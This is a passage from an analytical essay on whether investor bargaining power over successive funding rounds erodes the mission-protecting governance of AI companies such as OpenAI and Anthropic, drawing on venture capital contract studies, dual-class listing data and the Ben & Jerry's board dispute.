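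A company's valuation is investors' estimate of what its profits are worth under its current rules, so the ratio of the money it raises to its valuation is roughly the stake it sells. That stake was about 7% for Anthropic's share sales in November and would be much less for OpenAI's current round. Even the $100 billion or so that OpenAI may still have to raise by 2030 is only 8% of its $1.25 trillion valuation. By this rough test, neither company is close to having to weaken its mission lock.

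The test probably makes them look better than it should, because investors may expect the guardians never to interfere or the lock to weaken. They would pay less for a company whose lock they took seriously. But OpenAI's valuation would have to fall by 92% to drop below $100 billion.

A company that sells such small stakes also gains little by conceding to investors. If Anthropic's lock reduced its value by 5%, removing it would have let the company raise the same $107 billion by selling 6.8% of its shares instead of 7.1%. Its shareholders would have a much stronger motive to remove the lock, because the company would be worth about $79 billion more. But they would have that motive even if Anthropic never needed to raise money again, so it supports a more general worry about shareholders rather than the capital ratchet argument.

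### Money in instalments

Start-ups with excellent prospects still give investors a great deal of control, partly because the money arrives in instalments. *Engineering a Venture Capital Market* (Gilson, 2002) describes the usual practice, in which each round pays for the work up to the next milestone, such as a working prototype, and the parties then negotiate the next round from scratch. Existing investors generally have the right to take part but no duty to, even if the company has met all its targets.

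Staging the investment benefits both sides. Investors can stop before they have spent everything on a failing project, and a founder who accepts the arrangement shows confidence in the business plan. But staging also gives investors a regular opportunity to make demands. *The Structure and Governance of Venture-Capital Organizations* (Sahlman, 1990) called it "the key to the relationship between the entrepreneur and the venture capitalist". Weiss quotes this line in explaining why investors' leverage rises as a start-up uses up its cash.

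An existing investor's refusal makes it harder for the company to raise money elsewhere, because outsiders will suspect that the people who know the company best have seen something wrong. Gilson adds that existing investors often have a right of first refusal, which lets them take over any deal that an outsider negotiates. Suppose that a company is worth either $100 million or $40 million and that only its current investor knows which. An outsider offers to invest at a valuation of $70 million, the average. The current investor will match the offer if the company is worth $100 million, and will let the outsider overpay if it is worth $40 million. A sensible outsider therefore offers a valuation of no more than $40 million, and the current investor can invest in a $100 million company at little more than that valuation.

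Gilson thinks reputation usually restrains this kind of abuse. A venture capital firm has to keep finding good founders for its later funds, and founders and rival firms soon hear if it has treated someone badly. Reputation probably restrains a cloud company less when it invests in one or two AI developers and earns its money from other business.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also in a stronger position than the start-ups Gilson had in mind. OpenAI's reserves would last about three years at the rate it expects to burn cash, and Anthropic had spent little of what it raised before listing. A company with years of cash in hand can turn an investor down. Anthropic now publishes accounts, so outsiders do not have to guess its financial condition from how its existing investors behave. Staging would matter more if either company let its reserves run low.

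### What each side can get elsewhere

In a simple bargaining model, a company gets more from a deal with an investor when it has better alternatives. Suppose a company needs $20 million to finish a product that will earn $100 million. If the talks fail, the investor keeps the $20 million and the company takes its outside option, the best it can do without this investor. Suppose also that the two sides split the gain from agreeing equally. If the company's outside option is worth d million dollars, the gain in millions is 100 − 20 − d, and the company ends up with d + (80 − d)/2, or 40 + d/2.

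| Company's outside option | Value | Company keeps | Investor receives for $20m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close down | $0 | $40m | $60m |
| Finish a smaller version alone | $30m | $55m | $45m |
| Accept one rival investor's offer | $60m | $70m | $30m |
| Choose among investors content to break even | $80m | $80m | $20m |

The company needs the same $20 million in every row. The investor triples its money if the company would otherwise close, but makes no profit if several others would provide the money on break-even terms. The investor's alternatives also matter. If it could make a $10 million profit elsewhere, the company would keep $5 million less in each of the first three rows. In *The Effect of Capital Market Characteristics on the Value of Start-Up Firms*, which models a whole market of founders and venture capitalists, a larger supply of capital strengthens founders by improving their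 outside options.

So far the investor has taken its gains in shares, and even in the top row the company can give up 60% of its profits without changing its rules. But if the lock reduced expected profits to $15 million, all the company's shares together would be worth less than the $20 million it needs, and it would have to change its rules no matter how many investors it approached. The company can pay in shares only if its pledgeable income covers what the investor has the bargaining power to demand.

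A company that can raise money by issuing shares may still prefer to offer investors weaker governance rules. New shares dilute the stakes of founders and employees, while a weaker mission lock mainly harms the people the mission is supposed to benefit, who have no part in the negotiation. A founder might well weaken the lock to avoid dilution. This is a good reason to require the consent of guardians who own no shares and so gain nothing from avoiding dilution.

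### When a sincere guardian gives way

Guardians without shares can still care whether the company survives, which gives an investor leverage over them. In Weiss's example, a guardian whose company has run out of cash gives up a safety feature and releases a product worth 5 to society instead of 15, because closing down would be worth 0. Weiss concludes that only a "fundamentalist" who minimises risk whatever the consequences would be completely immune to this pressure. Such a guardian would let the company close, and society would lose the product worth 5.

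The example's most important assumption is that the company has nobody else to turn to. Suppose instead that a guardian who refuses has a probability p of finding another investor who will pay for the version with the feature. Refusing is then worth 15p on average and giving in is worth 5, so the guardian should refuse if p is more than one in three, which can be the case even with only one other potential investor.

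However, the required probability rises with the value of the product. If the product is worth V > 0 without the feature, the guardian should refuse only if p exceeds V/(V + 10). If V is 50, that is 83%. The more good the guardians think the company does, the easier they are to threaten. This is a problem for an AI company whose leaders believe that the world is much safer with a careful developer at the frontier, since they have the most to lose by letting the company fail.

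Weiss also assumes that closing is neutral for society. If closing would leave the market to a rival whose product is worth −20 to society, a guardian would give in even if the company's own product were worth −15.

The threat itself may be a bluff. Suppose the company needs another $10 million, and the investor's stake will be worth $33 million without the safety feature, $30 million with it, and nothing if the company closes. If the guardian refuses to give in, the investor should still pay the $10 million, because it would keep a stake worth $30 million instead of losing everything. A guardian who understands this can insist on the feature.

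The investor's threat to walk away becomes believable if keeping the feature would leave its stake worth only $8 million, less than the new money required. This is close to the pledgeable-income condition, under which an investor will walk away if the guardian's terms leave too little profit to repay what the company still needs. An investor in many companies might also let one fail to build a reputation that frightens the others, though doing so would be expensive.

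Yerramilli models threats by both investors and managers. An investor may threaten to close a healthy firm to get a larger share of its profits, because the firm would struggle to find another investor once the original one withdraws. But the manager of a failing firm can refuse to close it unless paid. The dependence between them is less one-sided when the investor has more to lose.

A guardian needs good information to call a bluff. Part-time trustees probably rely on the company's own managers to tell them how long the cash will last and how likely another investor is. Managers who want to release the product have a reason to make the company's financial position sound desperate.

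### The investors' case against guardians

Investors have a more respectable reason than greed to want a weaker lock. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, accept that guardians may give in too easily but argue that they may also do too much. Nobody can remove guardians who are self-appointed and fully insulated from shareholders, and no pay scheme can reward them for serving something as open-ended as humanity. As a result, they may hurt investors without helping the mission.

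The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board, in which nine of the eleven seats went to independent directors who chose their own successors. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could block uses of the trademark. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

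Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. Then in July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the firm that made and sold its ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever ended up in court. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and Unilever's market value fell by far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

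The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli firm what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter call this combination of harm to investors and to the mission "double trouble". Their second case is the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.

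Investors do not object to every company with a controlling trust or foundation. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey uses the company's profits to pay for a school, and the foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk uses its profits to fund medical research. Those guardians want the company to make money, so investors expect them to sacrifice very little profit. At an AI company, by contrast, the guardians may have to stop a profitable product.

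Fried and Reiter prefer what they call a kill switch, which lets a sufficiently large majority of a company's shareholders end the trust's role without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had already adopted one. They argue that it would deter the trustees from unreasonable decisions, and that investors would be unlikely to use it if humanity were really in danger. The second claim is less reassuring in the hard cases, where investors are sure to lose profit but the danger is uncertain.

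The best reply to Fried and Reiter is that the guardians lost in both of their cases. Unilever could reverse the boycott because it still ran the business, and OpenAI's staff could reverse the dismissal by threatening to leave. The missions suffered because other people controlled things the companies could not do without, which is Weiss's point about informal power. Guardians with wider powers might have protected the missions better, though investors could then have lost more.

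Ben & Jerry's is also an odd guide to what an AI company's guardians would do. By Fried and Reiter's account, the directors went beyond the company's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainability and farming. That supports defining guardians' powers carefully as much as it supports letting shareholders dismiss them. And two cases are too few to show how often fully insulated guardians fail, particularly when one of the arrangements worked tolerably for two decades.

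The history is mixed evidence for the ratchet. Unilever owned every share of Ben & Jerry's and still tolerated its board for more than twenty years, until it spun off its ice cream business in 2025. That December, Ben & Jerry's ousted the board's chair as it introduced term limits, and most of the directors have since left. But Ben & Jerry's was not repeatedly raising money from new investors, and the pressure came from a dispute over what the board had done.

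The risk Fried and Reiter describe reduces pledgeable income, because investors have to allow for losses that bring the mission no benefit. If they saw a 10% chance that the guardians would destroy half the company's value, they would pay 5% less for its shares. A company that raises all it needs by selling 7% of its shares can absorb that discount without changing its rules, but one that has to promise investors nearly all its profits cannot.

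## When investors compete to be let in

A company that many investors want to fund may be able to refuse their terms altogether. This is an objection to the ratchet argument's second premise, that a shortage of money gives investors bargaining power. If one investor threatens to leave unless it gets a board seat, a company with another willing investor stands to lose only the difference between the two offers.

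### What investors bid with

Rival investors can improve their offers by paying more for the shares, asking for fewer rights or accepting conditions themselves. Their choice depends on how much each right is worth to the two sides. Suppose several investors are bidding for a 10% stake that is worth $100 million to them, or $110 million if it comes with a veto over product launches. The founders would give up to $30 million to avoid the veto, so they prefer $100 million without it to $110 million with it. An investor who insisted on the veto would have to pay more than $130 million for a stake worth $110 million.

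The outcome changes if the veto adds $40 million to the value of the stake. Investors will then pay up to $140 million, and the founders will accept, because the extra money more than makes up for the veto. Competition gets the founders the deal they prefer, but that deal may not leave them in control.

An investor who only wants a financial return usually gains little from a veto in a fast-growing company and can lose a lot by being shut out. Competition among such investors should mostly raise the price and lead them to accept conditions to get in. OpenAI's October 2024 round, which raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation, fits this pattern. According to Futurism, citing the *Financial Times*, OpenAI asked investors not to fund rivals such as Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Companies rarely ask for this, since investors often want to spread their money across a promising industry.

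The request did not keep the two companies' investors separate for long. In December 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) quoted an investor who held shares in both. Although OpenAI was in a strong position, investors in the 2024 round could still ask for their money back if it did not restructure as a for-profit company within two years. OpenAI's managers wanted to restructure anyway, so they probably gave up little by accepting this condition, like the founders in the example who sell their veto for $40 million.

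### The terms founders have obtained

The law firm Goodwin describes the current market in Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In*. Private investment funds of all kinds held a record $4.63 trillion of unspent money in mid-2025, and many have a limited time in which to invest it. In the most competitive AI financings, founders can therefore ask for several protections at once:

- a majority of board seats, or seats with extra votes, which they keep even if they stop working at the company
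- shares with ten votes each
- vetoes, as shareholders, over mergers, later funding rounds and changes of direction
- limits on the investors' own vetoes

The last of these can remove most of an investor's power over a sale. If an investor puts in $50 million and can block a sale only when the sale would pay it less than three times that amount, it cannot block any sale that pays it $150 million or more.

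Some founders also negotiate two rounds at once, fixing a higher price for the second in advance. This gives investors one fewer chance to make new demands.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, obtained even more control at Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up she co-founded. The Information reported that, as part of a $2 billion fundraise, she essentially got a full veto over board decisions such as accepting a takeover offer, firing executives and setting their pay. Lawyers called this level of control unprecedented. Greg Sands, a venture capitalist at Costanoa Ventures, had seen a similar arrangement in a defence AI start-up's fundraising within the previous month.

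These accounts show that such terms are possible, but not how common they are. Goodwin gives no counts and stresses that only a narrow slice of the market gets them. Investors in other companies still receive their usual protections. OpenAI and Anthropic have been in that slice for most of their histories. In the summer of 2025, for example, Anthropic reportedly set out to raise about $5 billion and ended up selling $13 billion of shares. Landymore notes that since releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI has generally had little trouble raising more than it aimed for.

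### Votes at the stock market

Better statistics exist for companies that list on a stock exchange. A dual-class listing is one in which some shares carry more votes than others. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts them for American listings back to 1980. His yearly figures, added up, give these totals:

| | Technology | Other industries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–2014 | 162 of 2,973 (5%) | 474 of 5,094 (9%) | 636 of 8,067 (8%) |
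| 2015–2025 | 162 of 392 (41%) | 163 of 884 (18%) | 325 of 1,276 (25%) |
| 2025 alone | 15 of 31 (48%) | 22 of 59 (37%) | 37 of 90 (41%) |

Technology companies used to be less likely than other companies to list with unequal voting rights, but they are now much more likely to. In 2025, 41% of listings had unequal voting rights, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, though the 2025 figure comes from only 90 listings and was nearly double that for 2024.

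The share depends on which companies are included. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) puts it at about 35% for 2025, after leaving out companies with a particular tax-driven structure. The largest listings are the most likely to be dual-class. In 2025, dual-class companies made up roughly 80% of the market value of all venture-backed listings. When SpaceX listed in June 2026, investors paid more than $85 billion for shares even though Musk kept more than 80% of the votes with about 42% of the economic rights.

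Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs*, found evidence that bargaining power is one cause of rising founder control. Their sample of American listings from 1994 to 2019 covered 5,760 companies, 614 of them dual-class (freewritings.law, 2021). Founder-controlled dual-class companies rose from 3% of all listings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019. Dual-class control by anyone else, such as a parent company, stayed fairly stable.

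To test whether competition among investors was responsible, Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much money venture capital funds had raised but not yet spent in each industry, and how much they had invested in its late-stage start-ups the year before a listing. Within an industry, founders were more likely to have control when more money was available. They also had a larger wedge, the gap between their percentage of the votes and their percentage of the economic rights. In the example at the start, founders with 40% of the shares and 87% of the votes have a wedge of 47 points. The amount of available money did not predict control by parent companies or private equity firms, which do not normally need to attract outside private investors. This makes it less likely that dual-class shares had simply become fashionable.

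The results also held after adjusting for stock returns and merger activity in the industry. They are still correlations, and enthusiasm about an industry could both attract money and make investors trust its founders. But they are the best evidence that founders get more votes when investors have more money to place.

In the same research, founders also gained power when they needed less money. After cloud computing arrived in 2006, software start-ups could rent computers cheaply instead of buying them, and companies in the industries that benefited became more likely than companies elsewhere to give their founders control. One of them, the software company Veeva, took only $7 million from venture capitalists and was worth $4.4 billion soon after it listed in 2013. But for companies that train advanced AI models, computing has become the main reason to raise money. This second cause of rising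 founder control therefore supports the ratchet argument when applied to AI companies, even though the first supports the objection to it.

Investors do discount companies with extreme voting arrangements. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021), the researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that companies were valued more highly as the gap between founders' voting power and their ownership stake grew, but that the effect weakened and could reverse when the gap was very large. Even so, in Ritter's data, dual-class technology shares beat those of similar companies by about 19 percentage points on average over three years, while single-class technology shares trailed similar companies by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the difference, because the most promising companies are also best able to insist on them.

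### When only a few can pay

The more money a company needs, the fewer investors can provide it. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in 2026. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had agreed to provide $110 billion of that. The full $122 billion equals 2.6% of all the unspent money that Goodwin cites, most of which belongs to funds that could put only a small part of their capital into one company. If Amazon, Nvidia or SoftBank had withdrawn, an ordinary venture capital firm could not have replaced it.

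Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing power and chips. A supplier may want things a financial investor does not, such as a promise to use its chips or a say over which clouds offer the company's models. In the earlier example, the founders kept control because the veto was worth only $10 million to the bidders. The veto could be worth far more to a supplier, which might outbid everyone else for it.

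So far, though, suppliers have accepted weak voting rights in order to invest. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic stock at the time of its listing. Their supply contracts with Anthropic may give them informal leverage, but they did not get it through these shares.

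DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, had only one funder after Google bought it in 2014. Facebook had also been interested in buying it, and the founders got Google to promise an ethics board and to keep their technology out of military use. They then spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. DeepMind depended on Google throughout. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts that year.

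The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic is imperfect because Google owned DeepMind outright. Even if other investors had offered to fund an independent DeepMind, Google could have refused to sell. The founders could have resigned and started again, but they would have had to leave behind everything they had built. DeepMind is better evidence about timing. Its founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when there was another possible buyer, but they put off the question of legal control until there was no other buyer. Similarly, Goodwin argues that start-ups now tend to have the most leverage at their first large funding round rather than when they go public.

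In a stock market listing, by contrast, thousands of investors can buy and none of them negotiates the company's rules. They read the terms and decide what to pay. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that a few days before the sale, orders for Anthropic's shares reached nearly seven times the number on offer. Investors often ask for more shares than they expect to get, so this overstates demand. But the price rose sharply on the first day of trading. *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about* (Tully, 2026) cites Ritter's estimate that Anthropic could have raised roughly $20 billion more, about a quarter of what the offering brought in. Buyers were willing to pay that much more for shares that gave them almost no control over the company.

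### The fall in AI shares

Having several investors in good times protects a company less than it seems to, because investors can lose enthusiasm quickly and tend to lose it at the same time. If five investors each had an independent 50% chance of refusing to fund a company, the chance that all five refused would be about 3%. If all five react to the same fall in share prices, it could be close to 50%.

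The autumn of 2026 tested this. By 30 October the Nasdaq index was 7.8% below the record it had set on 6 October, and by mid-November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the same exchange, had fallen 13% from its peak. Borrowing also became more expensive (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*), so companies could not easily borrow instead of raising money from shareholders.

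In September, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion in October and then reduced the target to $20 billion as some investors scaled back their commitments, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reported that the company had secured about $11 billion by early November. A month later the round was still open, and OpenAI had moved its planned listing to the first half of 2027. One adviser to wealthy investors told the *Financial Times* that none of their clients wanted to take part.

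OpenAI has so far adjusted the price, amount and timing of the round. None of the published reports mentions investors asking for board seats, vetoes or changes to the nonprofit's powers. The reports may be incomplete, because private contracts often stay secret, and the terms could still change before the round closes. But a lower price is a small concession for a company of this size. To raise $20 billion, OpenAI would have to sell 1.43% of the company at the old valuation, 1.6% at the new one, and 3.2% if the new valuation halved.

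Companies do not always choose the cheapest concession. Start-ups sometimes accept stricter terms to avoid announcing a lower valuation, which would reduce the value of employees' shares and embarrass earlier investors. Kitson reports that some of OpenAI's backers were irritated that the company presented the fall in its valuation as a benefit, which suggests that the price mattered to both sides for more than financial reasons.

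The investors who remain also become more important. If an investor withdraws a $5 billion offer, the company loses a sixth of a full $30 billion round, but nearly half of the money if only $11 billion has come in. Dina reported that investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, would probably be OpenAI's largest backers, and that the deal would give OpenAI the option to lease new computing capacity in the region. A state fund that provides both money and compute is harder to replace than a venture capital firm. OpenAI's main protection is its large cash reserve, which lets it leave the round unfinished for a while.

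Anthropic sold its shares in the same falling market. It listed at $1.5 trillion, while investors had expected about $2 trillion over the summer. The lower valuation did not lead Anthropic to offer the public more control. The founders kept their majority of the shareholder vote, and the trust kept its power to elect most of the board. In the prospectus, Anthropic asked buyers "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms".

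The previous stock market slump had a similar result. Ritter counts 311 American listings in 2021 and 38 in 2022. The share of newly listed technology companies with unequal votes hardly changed, from 46% in 2021 to 45% over the next three years combined. In other industries it fell from 25% to 19%. But these figures leave out companies that stayed private. A company that would have had to give up votes to list in 2022 could wait, as OpenAI is doing now, and one that ran out of money while waiting would never appear in the data.

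### Founders' control and the mission

Nearly all of this evidence concerns founders, and most of their companies have no mission lock. Eric Baker, co-founder of the ticket seller StubHub, lost his position there about twenty years ago. When the company went public in September 2025, he held nearly 90% of the votes with 11% of the shares, according to Renaissance Capital's *StubHub founder's 100-to-1 super-voting rights* (2025). Those votes protect Baker from being ousted again, but they leave StubHub's direction up to him and don't commit the company to a mission.

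Founder control helps a mission if the founders believe in it, because other shareholders then cannot vote the lock away. But this protection depends on the founders continuing to want the mission. Some of the rights Goodwin describes continue after founders leave management, when the founders may know less about the company's work and care mainly about the value of their shares. Aggarwal and colleagues found that founders with more bargaining power were also less likely to accept a clause ending their extra votes.

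Concentrated votes can even make a company easier to take over. A founder who owns 10% of the shares, with ten votes each, has 53% of the votes if everyone else's shares carry one. A buyer can then gain control by persuading only the founder and buying a tenth of the company. Adams and Ferreira review theoretical work showing that control can change hands more easily when votes are concentrated, which the economists count as an advantage if the buyer would run the company better, but the company could also lose its mission in the sale. Many companies guard against this by cutting high-vote shares to one vote each when the founder sells them, though a founder with a majority may be able to change that rule.

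Competition among investors strengthens whoever negotiates for the company, normally its founders and managers. They can use that bargaining power to defend a trust or nonprofit that limits their own control, or to weaken it without much resistance. An investor who wanted a stronger mission lock for safety reasons would have no more leverage than one who wanted the lock removed, since the company could raise the money elsewhere.

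## Why concessions accumulate, and when they are taken back

The fourth premise of the ratchet argument is that a company does not get back what it concedes. Investors' bargaining power rises and falls, so if the terms of each funding round lapsed at the next one, one weak year would do little lasting harm.

Control can drift towards investors even if their bargaining position never improves, as long as they keep what they win. Suppose the control they could win in each round is scored from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely regardless of earlier rounds. If each round's terms replace the last, investors' control averages 50 in every round. If investors keep whatever they have won, their control equals the highest score so far, which averages 100 × n/(n + 1) after n rounds, or 67 after two rounds, 83 after five and 91 after ten.

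### How a right outlasts the round that created it

Start-ups usually issue a new series of preferred stock in each funding round, with its own contract. Delaware law gives a class of shares a separate vote on any charter amendment that would worsen its special rights, and investors often negotiate further vetoes. A company can therefore grant a right in one negotiation but need several groups' consent to remove it. If five groups must all agree, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

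The company could pay investors to give up their vetoes. Suppose five investors each value their veto at $2 million, and removing all five is worth $30 million to the company. Everyone could gain from a deal, but each investor can block it and may hold out for most of the $20 million surplus. A company short of compute also has other uses for its cash. And if most of the benefit would go to the public, nobody in the negotiation has much reason to pay.

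How much a veto threatens a mission lock depends on what it covers. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) explains that a veto lets investors block a transaction but not start one, and that starting one normally requires control of the board. An investor with a veto over charter amendments therefore cannot use it to abolish a trust, and an investor who favors the trust could use the veto to protect it. A veto over new share issues is more dangerous, because a company that needs money must get the holder's permission to raise it, and the holder can ask for a change to the lock in return.

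New investors can read the earlier contracts and have a reason to ask for terms at least as good, since they usually pay a higher price. They also reopen old terms. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) examined the contracts for 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies. In 34 of the later rounds, about 30%, the parties renegotiated something from an earlier round. Eleven of these changes concerned the share price at which preferred stock would automatically convert into ordinary stock. They typically raised it, which lets investors keep their special rights for longer. Some changes favoured the company instead, including five cases in which investors waived targets it had to meet before receiving more money.

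A deadline can do more damage than a veto because it makes leaving things as they are expensive. In 79% of the financing rounds Kaplan and Stromberg studied, investors could demand their money back after a set period, typically five years. This right works much like a loan's due date, except that the investor can keep the shares if they have done well. If an investor put in $50 million and asks for it back when the company has only $20 million to spare, the company must find another $30 million, sell itself or renegotiate. In about a third of the contracts with this right, failure to pay would give investors control of the board, the power to sell the company, or both.

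OpenAI's 2024 investors could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure by a deadline. A company that keeps its existing structure past such a deadline may have to replace the entire investment, on top of raising what it needs for compute.

### Dilution and the power to block a change

If a company's original shareholders neither buy nor sell shares, they together own (1 − s)ⁿ of it after n funding rounds that each sell a fraction s. If each round sells 15%, they own 0.85⁵, or about 44%, after five rounds. The amendment threshold determines whether that is enough to protect a mission lock. If a change needs 85% of the votes, anyone with more than 15% can block it. The original shareholders lose that power in the twelfth round, when their stake falls from 16.7% to 14.2%.

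The table shows when they would lose a blocking stake under three thresholds, if every share has one vote:

| Sold in each round | Left after five rounds | Can no longer block a simple majority | Can no longer block a 75% vote | Can no longer block an 85% vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 92% | 43rd round | 86th round | 118th round |
| 7% | 70% | 10th round | 20th round | 27th round |
| 15% | 44% | 5th round | 9th round | 12th round |
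| 20% | 33% | 4th round | 7th round | 9th round |

The first two rows use the stakes in OpenAI's current round and Anthropic's November sales. At one such round a year, dilution alone would take decades to overcome an 85% threshold. If each round dilutes existing holders by 15%, raising the threshold from a simple majority to 85% gives the original holders seven more rounds before dilution overcomes it.

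A fall in the share price speeds this up, because of the price-protection clauses that venture capital lawyers call ratchets. Kaplan and Stromberg found such clauses in about 95% of rounds. Suppose founders hold 100 shares and an investor has bought 25 more at $4 million each. The company then raises another $100 million by selling 50 shares at $2 million each. Without protection, the founders would own 57% of the company. The strictest clause, a full ratchet, would raise the first investor's holding to 50 shares, as if it had also paid $2 million each, and leave the founders with 50%. Most of the protected rounds that Kaplan and Stromberg studied used a milder formula, which averages the old and new prices. A common version of it would leave the founders with 56%.

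Selling non-voting shares doesn't dilute the original holders' votes. If the company sold only non-voting shares, the original holders would own 14% of it after twelve rounds that each diluted them by 15%, but they would still have every vote. If their shares had ten votes each and the new ones had one, they would have 62% of the votes. But investors who accept non-voting shares can negotiate for vetoes or board seats by contract.

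If a special share carries the right to elect directors, dilution threatens that right only by making it easier to win a vote to change the share's terms. Suppose removing the share's powers takes a proportion T of the votes, and supporters of the mission lock hold a proportion p. The lock survives as long as p is greater than 1 − T. New investors who do not care about the mission lower p, as does a founder who changes sides.

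The strength of a threshold depends on several details:

- **What it counts.** A majority of the votes cast can be much smaller than a majority of all votes. If holders of 60% of the votes take part, just over 30% is enough.
- **Whether shareholders can lower it first.** An 85% rule would be useless if a simple majority could delete it. Delaware law prevents this by requiring the same large majority to change such a rule in the charter.
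- **Who must propose the change.** In Delaware, the board normally has to approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote. Directors elected by a trust could refuse, unless the charter provides another route.
- **Whether it covers mergers.** A merger can replace a company's charter, so a threshold that applies only to amendments may leave a way around the lock.

### Who controlled the board as start-ups raised more money

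Ordinary start-ups provide the best data on whether investors accumulate control. Kaplan and Stromberg obtained their contracts, which date from 1987 to 1999, from 14 venture capital firms. They recorded when investors had a majority even if the founders met every target in the contract:

| Round | Contracts | Investors always control the board | Investors always control the shareholder vote | Founders' maximum share of the equity |
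|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, all money paid at once | 64 | 5% | 28% | 44% |
| First, some money held back | 34 | 24% | 65% | 31% |
| Second | 50 | 27% | 61% | 26% |
| Third | 31 | 35% | 61% | 24% |
| Fourth or later | 34 | 55% | 71% | 22% |

The rows contain different companies, and start-ups that need a fourth round may differ from those that don't. But Kaplan and Stromberg also compared two consecutive rounds of the same company in 90 cases. From one round to the next, the proportion with guaranteed investor control of the board rose by 11 percentage points, and the proportion with guaranteed control of the vote rose by 19.

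Ewens and Malenko found a similar pattern in a much larger and more recent sample. They followed the boards of 7,780 American start-ups that raised money between 2002 and 2017. They used regulatory filings and a commercial database, and checked many directors' affiliations by hand. After the first round, founders and other executives controlled 48% of the boards and investors controlled 20%. Neither side controlled the remaining 32%, where independent directors usually held the deciding vote. By the fourth round, investors controlled more than 60% of the boards.

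Their figures on the direction of change bear most directly on the fourth premise. When founders lost control of a board from one year to the next, control became shared 71% of the time. When shared control of a board ended, control went to investors 85% of the time and back to founders about 15% of the time, so reversals happened but were much less common than further losses. These percentages exclude boards on which control did not change.

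The pattern persisted after Ewens and Malenko adjusted for the founders' ownership stake, so dilution does not fully explain it. Nor are investors necessarily exploiting a shortage of money, since founders' skills and private knowledge matter most at the beginning, and a larger company may do better with professional managers. This reason for moving control to investors does not apply to a mission lock, because a trustee's judgment about safety is no less useful once a product is selling well. The start-up data may therefore overstate how quickly a trust would lose its powers.

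Founders may also give up control because doing so can make their company more valuable. In the sample of more than 6,000 private companies in *The throne vs. the kingdom*, valuations before new investment were 17.1% to 22.0% lower for each position the founder kept, whether control of the board or the job of chief executive. If the reductions compound, a company whose founder kept both would be worth 31% to 39% less than one whose founder kept neither. The causation could partly run the other way, if strong companies find it easier to recruit an outside chief executive. But a founder who believed that control lowered the valuation this much would hesitate to buy it back.

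Investors have become less likely to control a start-up's board by the end of its second funding round. They controlled 60% of boards at that stage among start-ups that raised their first round in 2003, but only about 25% among those that did so in 2013. Ewens and Malenko link this decline to the growing supply of private capital. They also found that cloud computing, which strengthened founders when companies listed, made investors less likely to control boards in the industries that benefited most from it.

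Investors still tended to gain control over successive funding rounds, but start-ups with more bargaining power could keep control for longer. The data are not enough to determine whether plentiful capital or high computing costs matter more for an AI company, because few of these start-ups are likely to have had a mission lock or raised nearly as much money.

Both studies also count all investors as one group. This makes sense in a dispute between founders and investors over selling the company, because the investors' interests are then fairly similar. It is less realistic for an AI company with a cloud provider, a state fund and a safety-minded donor among its shareholders. Six investors who together elect most of the board may not agree to weaken a trust.

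### What a stock market listing gives back

In *Venture Capital and the Structure of Capital Markets* (1998), the law professors Bernard Black and Ronald Gilson described a way for founders to recover control. To explain why the United States had a large venture capital industry while Germany and Japan did not, they argued that an active stock market lets investors implicitly promise founders that if they give up control now and the company succeeds, a listing will return it. They compared this to a call option, a right to buy something later on terms fixed in advance.

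The mechanism depends on preferred stock turning into ordinary stock. When a company lists, its venture capitalists normally convert their shares and lose their vetoes and their right to be paid first. They can usually start selling after about 180 days, and their directors gradually leave the board. Public shareholders are more scattered and rarely organise against management. If another company buys the start-up instead, the buyer gets full control.

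In 95% of Kaplan and Stromberg's rounds, conversion was automatic if the listing met certain conditions. Where the contract set a minimum share price, the median minimum was three times what the investors had paid. At that multiple, an investor who paid $10 a share would have to convert if the company listed at $30. If the company could get only $25, it would need the investor's agreement, and the investor could ask for something in return. A company that lists in a weak market may therefore have to bargain with its old investors again.

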